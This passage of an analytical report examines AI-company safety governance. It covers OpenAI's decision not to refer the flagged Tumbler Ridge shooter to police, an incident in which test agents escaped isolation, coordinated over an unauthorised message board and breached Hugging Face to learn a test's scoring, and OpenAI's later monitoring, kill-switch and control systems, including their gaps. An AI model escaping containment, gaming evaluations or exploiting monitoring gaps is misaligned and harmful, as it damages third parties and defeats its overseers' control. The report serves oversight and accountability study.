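In that case, 29 states accuse Meta of deliberately designing features that addict children and of collecting data on under-13s without their parents' consent. They sued in 2023, two years before Reuters exposed the chatbot standards. A trial for California, Colorado, Kentucky and New Jersey was due to open in Oakland on 18 August 2026, with the other 25 states to follow (Ortutay, 2026, *States take Meta to trial in California in the biggest fight yet*). The trial was expected to last six to eight weeks (ABC7 Chicago, 2026, *Opening arguments set to begin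 in Meta's federal trial over child safety*).

Meta disputes the allegations and says the evidence will show its commitment to young people. It had already lost two cases over harm to children and teenagers that year, and it reported $2.4 billion in legal expenses in July. The states' claims could in theory reach $1.4 trillion, almost the company's market value. A verdict on addictive design and data collection would not decide whether Meta is liable for what its chatbots tell a child.

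## The Tumbler Ridge account: a flagged user and a decision not to call the police

On 10 February 2026 an 18-year-old killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, and then herself. She killed her mother and 11-year-old half-brother at home, and five students and a teacher at the town's secondary school, according to the NPR report *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026). Around two dozen other people were injured.

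OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account in June 2025 over conversations about gun violence. The company considered telling the police and decided not to. Its own monitoring found the user eight months before the attack, whereas outsiders had to point out the problems at xAI and Meta. People now dispute how OpenAI handled the finding, and in particular whether someone overruled the staff who had read the conversations.

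### From the flag to the shooting

OpenAI gave its main account of the case in a letter to Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, on 26 February. O'Leary (2026), the company's vice president of global policy, wrote that an automated system had detected the account. Human reviewers then considered whether the user had broken OpenAI's rules and whether to refer the case to law enforcement. OpenAI closed the account for breaking the rules but "did not identify credible and imminent planning" that met its threshold for a referral.

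Some safety staff wanted to alert the police after the ban, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in *Ottawa says Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT report raises ‘serious questions’ about OpenAI* (Vennavally-Rao, 2026). *OpenAI Flagged Tumbler Ridge Suspect Months Before Mass Shooting*, Particle.news' summary of the Journal's reporting, says there were about a dozen of these employees and that company leaders declined to contact the police.

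After the ban, the user opened a second ChatGPT account. OpenAI has a system for spotting banned users who return, but the company discovered this account only after her name became public. It then passed the account to the police. As of late September, OpenAI had not answered a journalist's question about whether its systems had ever flagged the second account.

A ban does little about a person who may be dangerous, though it is a natural response to someone who breaks a product's rules. It doesn't stop them from harming anyone, and if they come back under another name, the company may not connect the new conversations with the old warning.

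OpenAI's first contacts with officials after the shooting also drew criticism. The British Columbia government says the company met provincial officials on 11 February without mentioning that it had flagged the account. Particle.news's *OpenAI Flagged Tumbler Ridge Suspect in 2025* reports that the next day OpenAI asked for a contact at the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP), the national police force.

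### The standard in June 2025

The nearest published version of OpenAI's referral standard dates from August 2025, two months after the ban. OpenAI wrote that a small team reviewed the conversations of users planning to harm others. The company said it "may refer" a case to law enforcement if the reviewers found "an imminent threat of serious physical harm to others". The team could ban accounts itself, but OpenAI did not say who made the final decision on a referral.

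Both this wording and O'Leary's require the danger to be imminent as well as real. That requirement works for a user who names a school and a date, but someone who writes about killing people for weeks without settling on a plan could be just as dangerous without meeting it. In this case, the attack came eight months after the ban. Even a reviewer who took the June conversations very seriously might have concluded, correctly, that no attack was imminent.

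O'Leary wrote in her letter that OpenAI had since made its referral criteria more flexible because a user might not discuss "the target, means, and timing" of planned violence. This suggests that the lack of such details had counted against referring the June account. Under the new criteria, OpenAI would refer it to the police.

According to this explanation, the fault lay in the standard, which was too strict. The reviewers applied it, the case did not meet it, and the company has now relaxed it. The people suing OpenAI allege instead that trained staff found a credible threat and someone more senior rejected their advice. If that is true, new criteria alone will not fix the problem, because a senior manager could still overrule a recommendation made under them.

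### What the lawsuits allege

The parents of a girl critically wounded at the school sued OpenAI in March, according to the Associated Press report *OpenAI sued by parents of girl critically wounded in Canada school shooting* (2026). Families of seven victims sued the company and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in April. On 2 September, people who had been at the school, including students, teachers and a principal, filed 30 more complaints in San Francisco. British Columbia filed its own suit there on 21 September, according to Weichel's CTV News report *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history* (2026). No court has tested any of the allegations.

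| Step | What OpenAI has confirmed | What plaintiffs allege |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | An automated system detected the account in June 2025 | The system flagged it for "gun violence activity and planning" |
| Review | Human reviewers considered a police referral | Investigators found a credible threat to real people and recommended telling the RCMP |
| Decision | The case did not meet the threshold, so OpenAI banned the account and did not alert the police | The global affairs team overruled the investigators, and Altman ratified the decision |
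| After the ban | The user had a second account, which OpenAI found after the shooting | OpenAI deactivated the first account but did not block the user permanently |

The allegation about the global affairs team is the most serious and the least certain. The team, led by veteran political strategist Chris Lehane, handles OpenAI's public relations, public policy and political relationships. The September complaints allege that Lehane or someone in his chain of command made the decision. One of them makes this claim "on information and belief", a legal phrase for something plaintiffs believe but do not know first-hand.

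Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told NPR it was "absolutely false" that Lehane was involved in the original referral decision or that the investigators report to Lehane. Kwon also denied that political or public relations factors played any part. The investigators and the legal department report to Kwon, who said they work together to set the standards for referrals and apply them to difficult cases.

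In the remarks Bond quotes, Kwon does not say who made the June decision or whether the investigators had recommended a referral. British Columbia's claim is narrower than the survivors'. The province alleges that the review team recommended telling the RCMP and that "company leadership" refused, which could be true even if global affairs played no part in the refusal.

The accounts of an internal disagreement support each other less than they seem to. According to Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Knew of Alarming Chats Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting* (2026), British Columbia's suit relies on the Journal's reporting and on whistleblowers, so the suit partly repeats a claim that was already public. Some staff probably wanted to call the police, since OpenAI has said it considered this. There is much less public evidence about who turned them down or why.

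### Who should make the decision

Whichever account is right, a company needs to decide in advance who may refer a case to the police and who may block a referral. The investigators are the obvious choice because they have read the conversations, are trained to assess threats, and have less reason than a communications department to worry about headlines. A referral would have revealed to the police, and perhaps later to the public, that someone had discussed gun violence with ChatGPT. A public relations team with a veto would therefore have a conflict of interest, even if its members meant well.

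Companies also have reasons to involve someone more senior. A referral gives private conversations to the state, sometimes in another country, and lawyers may need to check that the company can share them. People who look for threats all day may start to see them where none exist. But an executive who oversees the whole business has other interests to protect. By Kwon's account, the investigators and the lawyers who advise on their cases both report to such an executive. Tim Marple, who worked on the investigations team in 2024, complained to NPR that "the only people looking at safety systems" are those who profit from the technology.

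A sensible arrangement would let investigators refer urgent cases to the police without approval, and require anyone who overrules them to record a reason. Staff outside their chain of command could review the refusals every few months. Some decisions might still be bad, but the company could at least establish who had made them. Senior staff at OpenAI also went against the people who had examined the evidence most closely in April 2025, when they released the flattering ChatGPT update despite testers' doubts.

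Canada has considered moving part of the decision outside the company. According to CIPPIC, a Canadian technology law clinic, talks between Solomon and Altman reportedly covered a protocol for Canadian experts to assess flagged conversations and judge whether to notify the police. Those experts would have no stake in OpenAI's reputation, but more people would read private conversations, including many that never reach the police today.

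### Missed threats and needless police visits

Deciding when to report users to the police is harder than judging, after a mass shooting, that OpenAI should have reported one of them. The threshold has to apply to hundreds of millions of users, and a lower one will catch more real threats but also send police to more people who were never going to hurt anyone.

Let *q* be the chance that a flagged user will carry out an attack, *e* the chance that the police will prevent it if someone tells them, *H* the harm of the attack, and *W* the harm of a needless police visit. Looking only at that one case, a referral does more good than harm if

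*q* × *e* × *H* > (1 − *q*) × *W*.

If an attack is 10,000 times as bad as a needless police visit, and the police would prevent one attack in five, the company should refer anyone with more than about a 1 in 2,000 chance of attacking. If an attack is only 500 times as bad, the threshold rises to about 1 in 100. These numbers are invented, but both thresholds are far below what most people would call a credible and imminent threat. This is the best argument that the June standard was too strict.

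The formula leaves out several things that favour a stricter standard. Nobody can read a set of conversations and reliably tell a 1 in 2,000 chance from a 1 in 100 chance, or either from zero. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) points out that people also discuss violence for fictional, historical, political and personal reasons. Real plans are so rare that even a good detector would mostly flag harmless people. For some of them *W* would be large, because an armed officer at the door can frighten or endanger someone already in crisis.

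The harm also reaches people whom the company never reports. If users come to believe that a dark thought typed into ChatGPT may be reported to the police, some will stop typing such thoughts. They would miss the crisis lines and encouragement to seek help that ChatGPT is supposed to offer, and OpenAI would fail to detect the few who are dangerous. OpenAI accepted a version of this argument for self-harm in August 2025, when it said that, to respect users' privacy, it did not refer such cases to the police.

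Monitoring has already raised privacy concerns. When OpenAI disclosed that its staff could read conversations and pass them on, the German technology site heise online concluded in *OpenAI reads ChatGPT in case of doubt with* that the company was apparently always reading, and asked whether it scanned every conversation. A monitor that looks for violent plans has to process many harmless conversations to find them, though people read only a small share.

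Edelson PC's *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice* asks whether the company's policies took account of the risk of not reporting, "or only the risk of over-reporting". Edelson represents the victims and so is not neutral, but the question is a good one. A needless referral to the police can anger a user and bring bad press within days, while a missed one usually has no consequences, because most people who write about violence never commit any. A company that learns only from complaints will therefore tend to set its threshold for referral too high.

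Lawsuits, by contrast, push companies toward reporting. If courts punish companies for failing to call the police but never for calling needlessly, a company's safest course is to report almost anyone. A legal duty to report could have the same effect unless it also protected people from careless referrals.

### What OpenAI changed

In the weeks after the shooting, the Canadian government pressed OpenAI to change. Ministers met company leaders on 24 February and were disappointed that OpenAI presented no substantial new safety measures, according to Bloomberg Law's *Canada Wants OpenAI to Give Safety Proposals After Mass Shooting* (2026). BetaKit's *OpenAI says it would have reported Tumbler Ridge shooter to police* reports that the justice minister threatened legislation unless the company changed quickly. O'Leary's letter came two days after the meeting.

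OpenAI promised direct contact points for Canadian police, better detection of banned users who return, and regular reviews of the thresholds in its automated systems. Mental health and behavioural experts now help assess difficult cases.

OpenAI described the new process in more detail in April. Automated tools flag an account or conversation, and a trained reviewer reads it in context, looking at surrounding messages and any pattern over time. The reviewer can dismiss the case, find a violation or escalate it. A few cases then go to a deeper investigation, which uses structured criteria to assess the overall risk. If the conversations indicate "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others", OpenAI notifies the police.

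The wording is firmer than in August 2025, when OpenAI said only that it "may" refer such a case. The risk must still be imminent, but a user no longer has to state a target, means and timing. Users can appeal against a ban, but OpenAI mentions no similar procedure for users it has reported to the police. Those users may not know about the report until officers arrive.

OpenAI seems to have begun relaxing its referral criteria before the shooting. O'Leary wrote in February that the company had brought in experts "several months ago" and had changed its referral protocol over the same period. If the new criteria were already in use before 10 February, reviewing old bans against them could have led OpenAI to report the June account in time. Companies can easily miss this step because they normally apply new criteria only to new alerts, and cases that fell just short of the old criteria stay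 closed.

In March, the minister, Solomon, asked OpenAI to re-examine every message it had flagged in the past year and reconsider whether to refer it to the RCMP (Osman, 2026, *Ottawa demands OpenAI revisit ChatGPT messages flagged for safety reasons*). By 10 April, Canada's AI safety institute had access to all of OpenAI's "protocols" and was preparing a report (meadowlakeNOW, 2026, *Minister says AI safety institute now looking at OpenAI protocols*). The institute can judge from these documents whether the new rules are reasonable, but it would also need to see a sample of decisions to find out whether staff follow them.

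On 30 October OpenAI announced further limits. ChatGPT will give all users less detail about past mass attacks, and give teenagers less practical information about weapons. According to *ChatGPT teen safety* (Constantin, 2026), ChatGPT will also be able to end a chat when someone fixates on seriously harming another person, and OpenAI may pause the account if this happens repeatedly. Since July, the company has alerted parents with linked accounts when it deactivates a teenager's account over violence, and it is working on alerts for paused accounts.

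The alerts may not work as planned. For the Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, updated in October 2026, testers openly discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen accounts linked to a parent, and no alert arrived. That result does not cover alerts about violence, but OpenAI had advertised parental notifications for dangerous chats as one of the product's protections.

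### British Columbia's suit

The province argues that "one telephone call to the RCMP could have prevented the tragedy". It wants damages to cover the costs of recovery, and officials have said the proceeds would help build a new school. It also wants a court order changing how OpenAI handles conversations that could lead to violence. Altman has apologised for not alerting the police, but Niki Sharma, the province's attorney general, said OpenAI had not taken meaningful steps to address the community's concerns.

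Whether a call to the police would have prevented the shooting depends on what they would have found in June 2025 and what the law would have let them do. OpenAI has hinted at this argument. It asked the court to dismiss dozens of the earlier claims, saying that a court in British Columbia should hear them because the shooting involves local policing, mental health treatment, firearms regulation and schools. Many of the witnesses and records are also there. Sharma replied that the decision not to report the user took place in the United States.

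Much of the evidence about that decision is still private. OpenAI refused the province's request for the chat records. Three days after the province sued, the magazine Mother Jones published the first public description of the conversations, written by a journalist who had reviewed "significant portions" of them. Those portions came from both of the user's accounts, but the reviewers' judgement in June 2025 has to be assessed on what they could see then. A trial could force OpenAI to produce the reviewers' notes and the messages in which staff argued about the case. Those records would do more to settle the dispute over global affairs than further statements from either side.

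### What 200 referrals can show

From July to September 2026, OpenAI referred over 200 cases to the police or other authorities, or about two a day. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, notes that the company did not say which countries received them, how many led to arrests or charges, or how the total compared with earlier quarters. OpenAI now refers people to the police regularly, but without an earlier figure, readers cannot tell whether the new criteria increased referrals. Even a clear rise could result from better detection, a lower threshold, more users or greater fear of lawsuits.

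OpenAI said the referrals were "making a positive difference in disrupting violent plots" and linked to two news reports. One concerns a Brazilian farmer accused of using ChatGPT to discuss plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. OpenAI told the FBI, which passed the information to Brazil's justice ministry. He spent 54 days in custody and was released on 13 August with an electronic bracelet and an order to stay away from his son.

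If the accusation is true, the referral may have saved a child's life. But the man's lawyer denies his guilt and argues that OpenAI handed over only what he had typed, without ChatGPT's replies. Those replies could matter a great deal, for instance if they showed that the conversation was a story or that the chatbot had encouraged him. Judging by the dates, he was arrested around 20 June, so this referral apparently came before the third quarter began. The other report is about a cyberstalking case in Florida. Two examples are little evidence of how the other referrals turned out.

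OpenAI already publishes exact counts of other kinds of report. Its *Trust & transparency* page lists 126,597 reports to the American clearing house for child exploitation cases between January and June 2026, and 28 emergency requests from governments for user data. The page doesn't list how many times OpenAI warned authorities about violence.

OpenAI may publish more data in its Community Safety Report, which it announced in the same October post. The first edition is due in early 2027 and will cover the second half of 2026, with updates every six months. OpenAI promises to explain how it detects and responds to violence, give anonymised examples and include "relevant data". It has not committed to particular statistics, such as referrals by country or the number of accounts banned.

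The number of bans would be especially useful, because the Tumbler Ridge user was banned and not referred. If OpenAI banned 300 people for violent activity in a quarter and reported 200 of them, it would have a very different threshold for reporting from a company that banned 30,000 and reported 200. To judge whether its threshold was right, OpenAI would also need to know how many of the people it reported turned out to be harmless, and how many of those it only banned went on to hurt someone. It would need help from the police for both figures, and would probably still miss attackers whom no one had linked to ChatGPT.

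## The Hugging Face attack and the warnings before it

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. An *agent* is a model that works through a task on its own, using tools such as a browser or a command line. Nobody had told the agents to attack anyone. OpenAI had more control here than in the Tumbler Ridge case, where its staff had to judge a stranger's intentions from conversations. It owned the models, the computers and the test, and its staff had the authority to shut the test down.

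The agents were working on ExploitGym, which measures how well a model can find and exploit flaws in software. OpenAI uses such tests to decide what safeguards a model needs before release. For these tests, it turns off the filters that normally block hacking, because they would hide what the model can do, and relies on isolating the agents instead. The isolation failed, and between 11 and 13 July the agents gained control of parts of Hugging Face's systems and copied private code and data, as OpenAI's technical report on the incident describes.

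Hugging Face noticed the attack before OpenAI did, and announced a security incident on 16 July. The next day OpenAI, as a concerned customer, asked whether the attacker had reached its data. OpenAI traced the attack to its own agents on 20 July, and only because other agents had set off an alert by attacking OpenAI's own network. It told Hugging Face that day and the public on 21 July.

### What staff had noticed

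Months before the attack, two OpenAI employees emailed top executives to say that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. Executives replied that the tests had to move as fast as possible to release the models on time. The employees said no further protections followed. The New York Times saw the messages and described them in an article that Business Standard carried as *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026).

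OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the company is committed to safety, takes every concern seriously and has internal channels for reporting problems. He added that OpenAI had slowed some of its AI development and knew it had to improve faster. In Yang Liang's Chinese summary of the article, *消息称 AI 失控前 OpenAI 已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视* (2026), which is the source for this reply, Pusateri did not dispute the emails. Pointing to reporting channels also does not address the employees' warnings, since these employees had already reached the top of the company.

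OpenAI's own account adds three more occasions when staff saw signs of trouble.

| Date in 2026 | What staff saw | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team saw an agent using an unauthorised message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | Leaders handling the July outage did not know about the message board |
| 27 June | A security tool raised an alert, which responders traced to an ExploitGym run | On-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop |
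| 5 July | After an outage, responders found that someone had taken administrator control of a shared internal service | OpenAI took the service offline, rebuilt it and restarted its cybersecurity tests on 7 July |

Detection worked at least partly each time. In May, escalation of the sighting failed. In June, the right people looked at the alert but made the wrong decision. In July, they acted within hours but treated the problem as a flaw in one piece of software and fixed only that. Agents were back on the internet the day after the tests restarted.

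OpenAI's account suggests that the responders in June had linked the alert to agents messaging one another. If so, two groups of staff knew about the messages by the end of June, but the leaders who dealt with the outage a week later had heard from neither group. OpenAI conceded in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that weak escalation had contributed to the attack and that it should have responded sooner to some early signals.

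If the team had stopped to investigate in May, that could have changed the test and also made the research model behind most of the attack less dangerous. The team had seen this conduct while models were still in training. OpenAI later found that training had rewarded agents for some of it, and that the more serious kinds of unauthorised communication rose sharply during one of the runs that produced the research model.

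Yang cites employees who say that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and its chief information security officer, Dane Stuckey, made many of the everyday security decisions, and that the chief executive, Sam Altman, was not closely involved. A company president has to consider release dates as well as security. Under the three lines model, someone outside that chain of command would be responsible for challenging such decisions.

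Google, Meta and Anthropic have all disclosed similar cases of models leaving their test environments and attacking other systems. But OpenAI has had the most incidents of worrying behaviour, with more than a dozen.

### The gap in monitoring

OpenAI already had monitors that might have raised the alarm sooner. They read a model's actions and its *chain of thought*, the working notes it writes before acting. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August 2026, OpenAI explained that it had concentrated this monitoring on internal deployments of its most capable models and on its main runs of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts at tasks. It had judged these uses the riskiest because they can combine advanced abilities with access to tools, sensitive systems and networks.

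The monitors did not cover every training run or test in which a model could use tools, and they did not run on the tests that led to the attack. Even in the priority areas, OpenAI claimed to cover only "many" of its main training runs and a large majority of its internal coding agents. The technical report describes even narrower coverage, with monitoring initially focused on internal coding rather than research.

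The ranking made some sense, because an agent that writes OpenAI's code can damage that code today, whereas an agent in an isolated test is supposed to be unable to reach anything important. But that reasoning holds only if the isolation works. The models were being tested for hacking ability without the usual filters, and without the instructions and surrounding software that customers' models run with. OpenAI later found that adding ChatGPT's instructions and software could make a model more than 100 times less likely to break into infrastructure during the same test.

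OpenAI calculates that the monitoring it had in place by late August would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That estimate is probably too favourable, because it applies an expanded system to an attack that OpenAI's engineers had already studied closely. The value of an earlier alert would also have depended on how staff responded, and when they received an alert on 27 June, they investigated it and let the run continue.

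### What METR could investigate

OpenAI let outside researchers, two from METR and one from Redwood Research (an AI safety organisation), examine the agents' behaviour. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that they spent six days at OpenAI over three visits between 29 July and 16 August. They took no payment but used about $400,000 of free access to OpenAI's models. OpenAI gave them about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' full reasoning and more than 70,000 messages and files, and they questioned nine researchers.

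About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart were exchanging messages, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Roughly 95% of the agents involved ran on the research model, which OpenAI never intended to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells to the public.

Many of the agents had tasks that nobody could complete as set. ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30–40% of its targets are impossible to exploit in the intended way. The attack seems to have been mainly an attempt to find out how the test was scored, and agents joined it even after noting in their reasoning that it was outside their task. They wrongly expected OpenAI to check how they had found each answer, so the attack gained them nothing.

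The investigation provides much less information about the organisation. OpenAI and the researchers agreed on seven questions, all about the models, the test and the agents' conduct. The questions did not cover how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, how it had run its own investigation or how good its planned fixes were. The message board activity in May was also out of scope, and the researchers saw only one transcript from before 6 July. They therefore could not establish who had known about the warnings or why the tests continued.

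The investigators also say they could not run the research model themselves or search OpenAI's systems directly. Because the transcripts were so long, they delegated much of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack, and could not rule out that it had misled them. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report, though they say the text notes any removal that was important to their conclusions. They also did not want to discourage other companies from inviting investigators in, and acknowledge that this affected some judgement calls in drafting and editing.

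According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR says a fuller investigation would trace misbehaviour back to the training that caused it and check whether the developer's fixes address that cause, which could take weeks or months. In a LessWrong discussion of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior*, one commenter accused OpenAI of imposing "extremely restrictive terms" and then taking credit for an independent investigation. The commenter wanted access like that of the US National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates plane crashes.

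OpenAI deserves some credit for inviting the researchers back twice, the second time with a much fuller set of transcripts after they pointed out gaps. But OpenAI chose which questions they would investigate, which an airline can't do after a crash, and it left out the ones about its own management.

### Two pauses in training

OpenAI began shutting down the ExploitGym runs on 19 July. It then stopped running its most capable models in its research clusters wherever a run could execute code or use tools that could reach the internet. Engineers restored a restricted way of running code fairly quickly, then reviewed the remaining workloads one by one to decide which could safely resume.

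By 23 July, staff reported that they had shut down all work involving the research model and closely related models. Six days later, they found another version and shut that down too.

OpenAI then paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release, while engineers strengthened the research environments, tested them with simulated attacks and extended the monitoring. It also delayed its largest planned training run, which was still on hold on 26 August while smaller runs tested the new safeguards. Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that OpenAI also moved staff to security and safety work.

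On 20 September, soon after the new safeguards were introduced, an agent in a training run got past its network restrictions and contacted a public chatbot. An alert went off within 15 minutes and staff were reviewing it three minutes later, according to Wu Hanying's report for the Chinese broadcaster CCTV, *接连发生失控事件 OpenAI再次暂停其最先进模型训练* (2026). Staff took two and a half hours to end the run. Under the rules OpenAI had published in August, staff should pause an activity after a top-priority alert unless they can show within 30 minutes that it is false. TechSpot reported in the headline of *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) that the "kill switch failed". Detection had improved greatly since July, but the means of stopping a run was now the weak point.

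On 25 September OpenAI disclosed that it was reviewing several incidents from the summer in which its agents had acted unexpectedly on US government websites. Hours later it paused training of its latest models, along with evaluations and inference with tools (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*). OpenAI promised to resume only when it was confident that it had additional safeguards, and said it expected to pause again.

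Four weeks later, on 23 October, OpenAI announced that it had resumed training with tighter security and no internet access (Reuters, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul*, 2026). In *Securing our frontier model training environment*, OpenAI described using its strongest models to attack the new defences. Setting a condition for restarting was better than waiting for public attention to fade, but only OpenAI judged whether it had met that condition.

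### Why the response cost more than a precaution

OpenAI wrote that securing its research had caused "great cost and delays" but gave no total. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, asked OpenAI for $100 million worth of computing power to build cyber defences, ITPro reported in *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*. California has sued OpenAI over the attack.

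Better monitoring of the tests would probably have taken far fewer resources than pausing training did. OpenAI now estimates that monitoring adds about 20% to the computing power used by the work it covers. If tests like ExploitGym use 5% of a company's research computing, monitoring them would take another 1%, or about half a week of the company's entire research computing over a year. If the training that OpenAI paused for two weeks normally uses half of that computing, the pause lost the equivalent of one week of all research computing, enough for nearly two years of monitoring. The 5% and the half are invented figures, and the loss was smaller than this to the extent that idle machines were put to other uses, as some surely were. But the comparison also leaves out the delayed training run, the September pause and the engineers' time, which would add to the loss.

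A precaution can be narrow, but a response to an attack has to cover everything that might share the same weakness. Such a response also changes the burden of proof. Before July, anyone who wanted to stop a run had to show that it was dangerous, but afterwards engineers had to show that each workload was safe before restarting it.

The comparison is still rough. The Times describes the employees' emails as expressing a worry about monitoring, and it is unclear what specific change would have satisfied the employees. More alerts might not have prevented the attack, given how staff handled the one in June. Early evidence that its next model, Astra, might be dangerously good at hacking gave OpenAI a second reason to slow down in August. Some of the security work would have been necessary anyway. Newspapers rarely report on ignored warnings that came to nothing, so this case makes ignoring a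 warning look more reckless than it usually is.

Even so, if the precaution cost a twentieth as much as the response, it was worth taking as long as it had more than a 5% chance of making the response unnecessary.

When companies underspend on safeguards, it is usually because other people bear most of the loss. That explains less here, because the delays fell on OpenAI itself. Even executives who cared only about the release schedule had good reason to heed the warnings. A more likely explanation is that they could see exactly how extra monitoring would slow the next release, while the attack was still only a possibility.

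OpenAI has since promised clearer rules on when staff must escalate a problem, which teams must respond, and who may stop a run or approve its restart. It also has an internal group of safety leaders who advise management, and a board committee that oversees safety and security. Clearer rules might well have changed what happened on 27 June. They would do less to help the two employees who asked for better monitoring, because there was not yet any incident to escalate and executives could still tell them that the release cannot wait.

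## What monitoring covers, costs and demands of staff

On 18 August 2026, after the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI announced a monitoring system that included new software and rules for staff, along with an estimate of the cost.

Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reports that the July tests went unmonitored because OpenAI had underestimated what the model could do, according to its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. A developer that monitors only the models it already considers dangerous is likely to repeat this mistake, since monitoring is one way it finds out which models are dangerous.

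### From cheap detectors to paged staff

The new system works in stages because examining everything closely would cost too much. The first stage uses *activation classifiers*, small detectors that read a model's internal activity while it runs. A model produces text one fragment, or token, at a time, and the classifiers check every token. This takes little extra computation because they only read activity that the model has to compute anyway.

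When a detector finds something suspicious, it passes the case to automated investigators, which use more computing power the further the case goes. The investigators examine what the model did with its tools, its reasoning where available, and the whole sequence of events. OpenAI says they look for unauthorised access, data theft, destructive behaviour and attempts to defeat safeguards.

OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (October 2026) divides automated monitoring into four layers: the detectors, a model that reviews what they flag, an agent that investigates, and a further automated investigation. Human responders come next. OpenAI tests the system on recorded incidents and simulated attacks, and also audits current internal traffic. The audits matter because alert counts leave out whatever the detectors missed.

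Anthropic and Google DeepMind have described similar designs for catching misuse by customers, according to *AI Safety at the Frontier*, a digest of research papers from January 2026. Anthropic's detectors check a user's request together with the model's answer for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Google DeepMind's detectors check only the request, for signs of cyberattacks. Checking only the request leaves less text to process, but it can miss harmful answers to requests that look harmless.

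### The 30-minute rule

OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of its monitoring system detecting something worrying. If the system finds a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. They then have 30 minutes to determine conclusively that the alert is false. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

This rule settles in advance an argument that staff would otherwise have during an emergency. Without it, whoever wants to stop an expensive training run has to persuade everyone else, and the people running it can keep asking for more time to investigate. Under the rule, if staff are still in doubt after half an hour, that is a reason to stop. If the rule had existed on 27 June and the system had given that day's alert top priority, on-call staff would have had to pause the ExploitGym run, because they had explained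 the alert but had not shown that it was false.

The rule could still weaken in practice. Staff have to judge what counts as conclusive, and the research team, which loses the most from a pause, helps make that judgement. Staff who have paused three runs without finding a problem may also dismiss the fourth alert more quickly. Someone outside the three teams could check for this by reviewing a sample of the alerts the teams dismissed.

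The two time limits also add up. If an alert takes 30 minutes to arrive and another 30 to assess, the agent runs for an hour, plus the time the system took to detect the problem. Stopping the run can take longer still, as it did on 20 September.

### Control Room

In November OpenAI announced Control Room, a central system for tracking and stopping research jobs. It covers training, tests and data processing. According to 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), a Chinese news report, a monitor stops a job by sending Control Room the job's identification number. When the job next requests output from the model, the software running the model checks whether the job still has permission and refuses the request.

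Output stops within 35 seconds of the instruction. The delay occurs because the system briefly stores permissions instead of checking them each time, and OpenAI is trying to remove this delay. Because OpenAI cuts off the model itself, the cutoff works even if the researcher who wrote a program didn't include a way to stop it.

OpenAI's *Control Room* adds that the system also stops model output if Control Room itself goes down. This already applies to all research jobs on the company's most advanced models, 凤凰网 reports, and OpenAI is extending it to other research. The choice could be disruptive, because a fault in one service can now halt the company's most important work, but it means OpenAI never has to run these models without a way to stop them.

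Control Room cannot shorten the time that staff spend deciding. For one kind of alert, OpenAI has automated the first decision. If a monitor detects that a model in research has reached the internet, the system pages security staff and stops the job. This will sometimes interrupt harmless work, but it lets staff investigate after the agent has stopped.

### What OpenAI monitors at each stage

On 18 November OpenAI published *Managing frontier AI risk*, which describes its safeguards from training to public release. The document divides a model's life into three stages, and a model must pass a safety review before moving to the next. The table draws on 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a detailed Japanese report on the document.

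| Stage | Who uses the model | Main protections | Role of monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research | Researchers, in isolated environments without internet access | Isolation and monitoring | Covers all output from the most advanced models |
| Internal deployment | Employees, for everyday work | The model's own training, filters and monitoring | Covers all output, with special attention to data leaving the company |
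| External deployment | Customers and the public | The model's own training, filters and later investigation | AI agents and people look for dangerous users, including across several accounts |

This is a large expansion in three months. In August, OpenAI required the new monitoring only for training and tests in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol used tools, and for all tool use by its next model, Astra. OpenAI now claims to monitor most uses outside the company rather than all of them.

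OpenAI gives three reasons for applying the strictest controls to research. Research models have not finished the safety training and reviews they need for release. Researchers sometimes run much larger set-ups than customers do, such as the 10,000 agents that worked on the Navier–Stokes problem in mathematics. Training also produces a huge number of actions that nobody reviews individually.

OpenAI calls internal deployment a major change in risk. It gives a model access to the internet and to the company's Slack messages, source code and internal systems. Before deploying a model internally, staff replay records of earlier coding work to test how it behaves. Employees who use Codex, the company's coding assistant, must normally also use a tool that checks risky actions and sends them back to the employee.

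Before publicly releasing its most capable models, OpenAI re-examines alerts from internal use to see whether the model's behaviour has changed. An alert too minor to stop anyone's work can therefore still count as evidence in the launch decision. In April 2025, when testers felt that something was wrong with the flattering ChatGPT update, OpenAI had no comparable record to weigh against its favourable A/B tests.

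### How many people the alerts need

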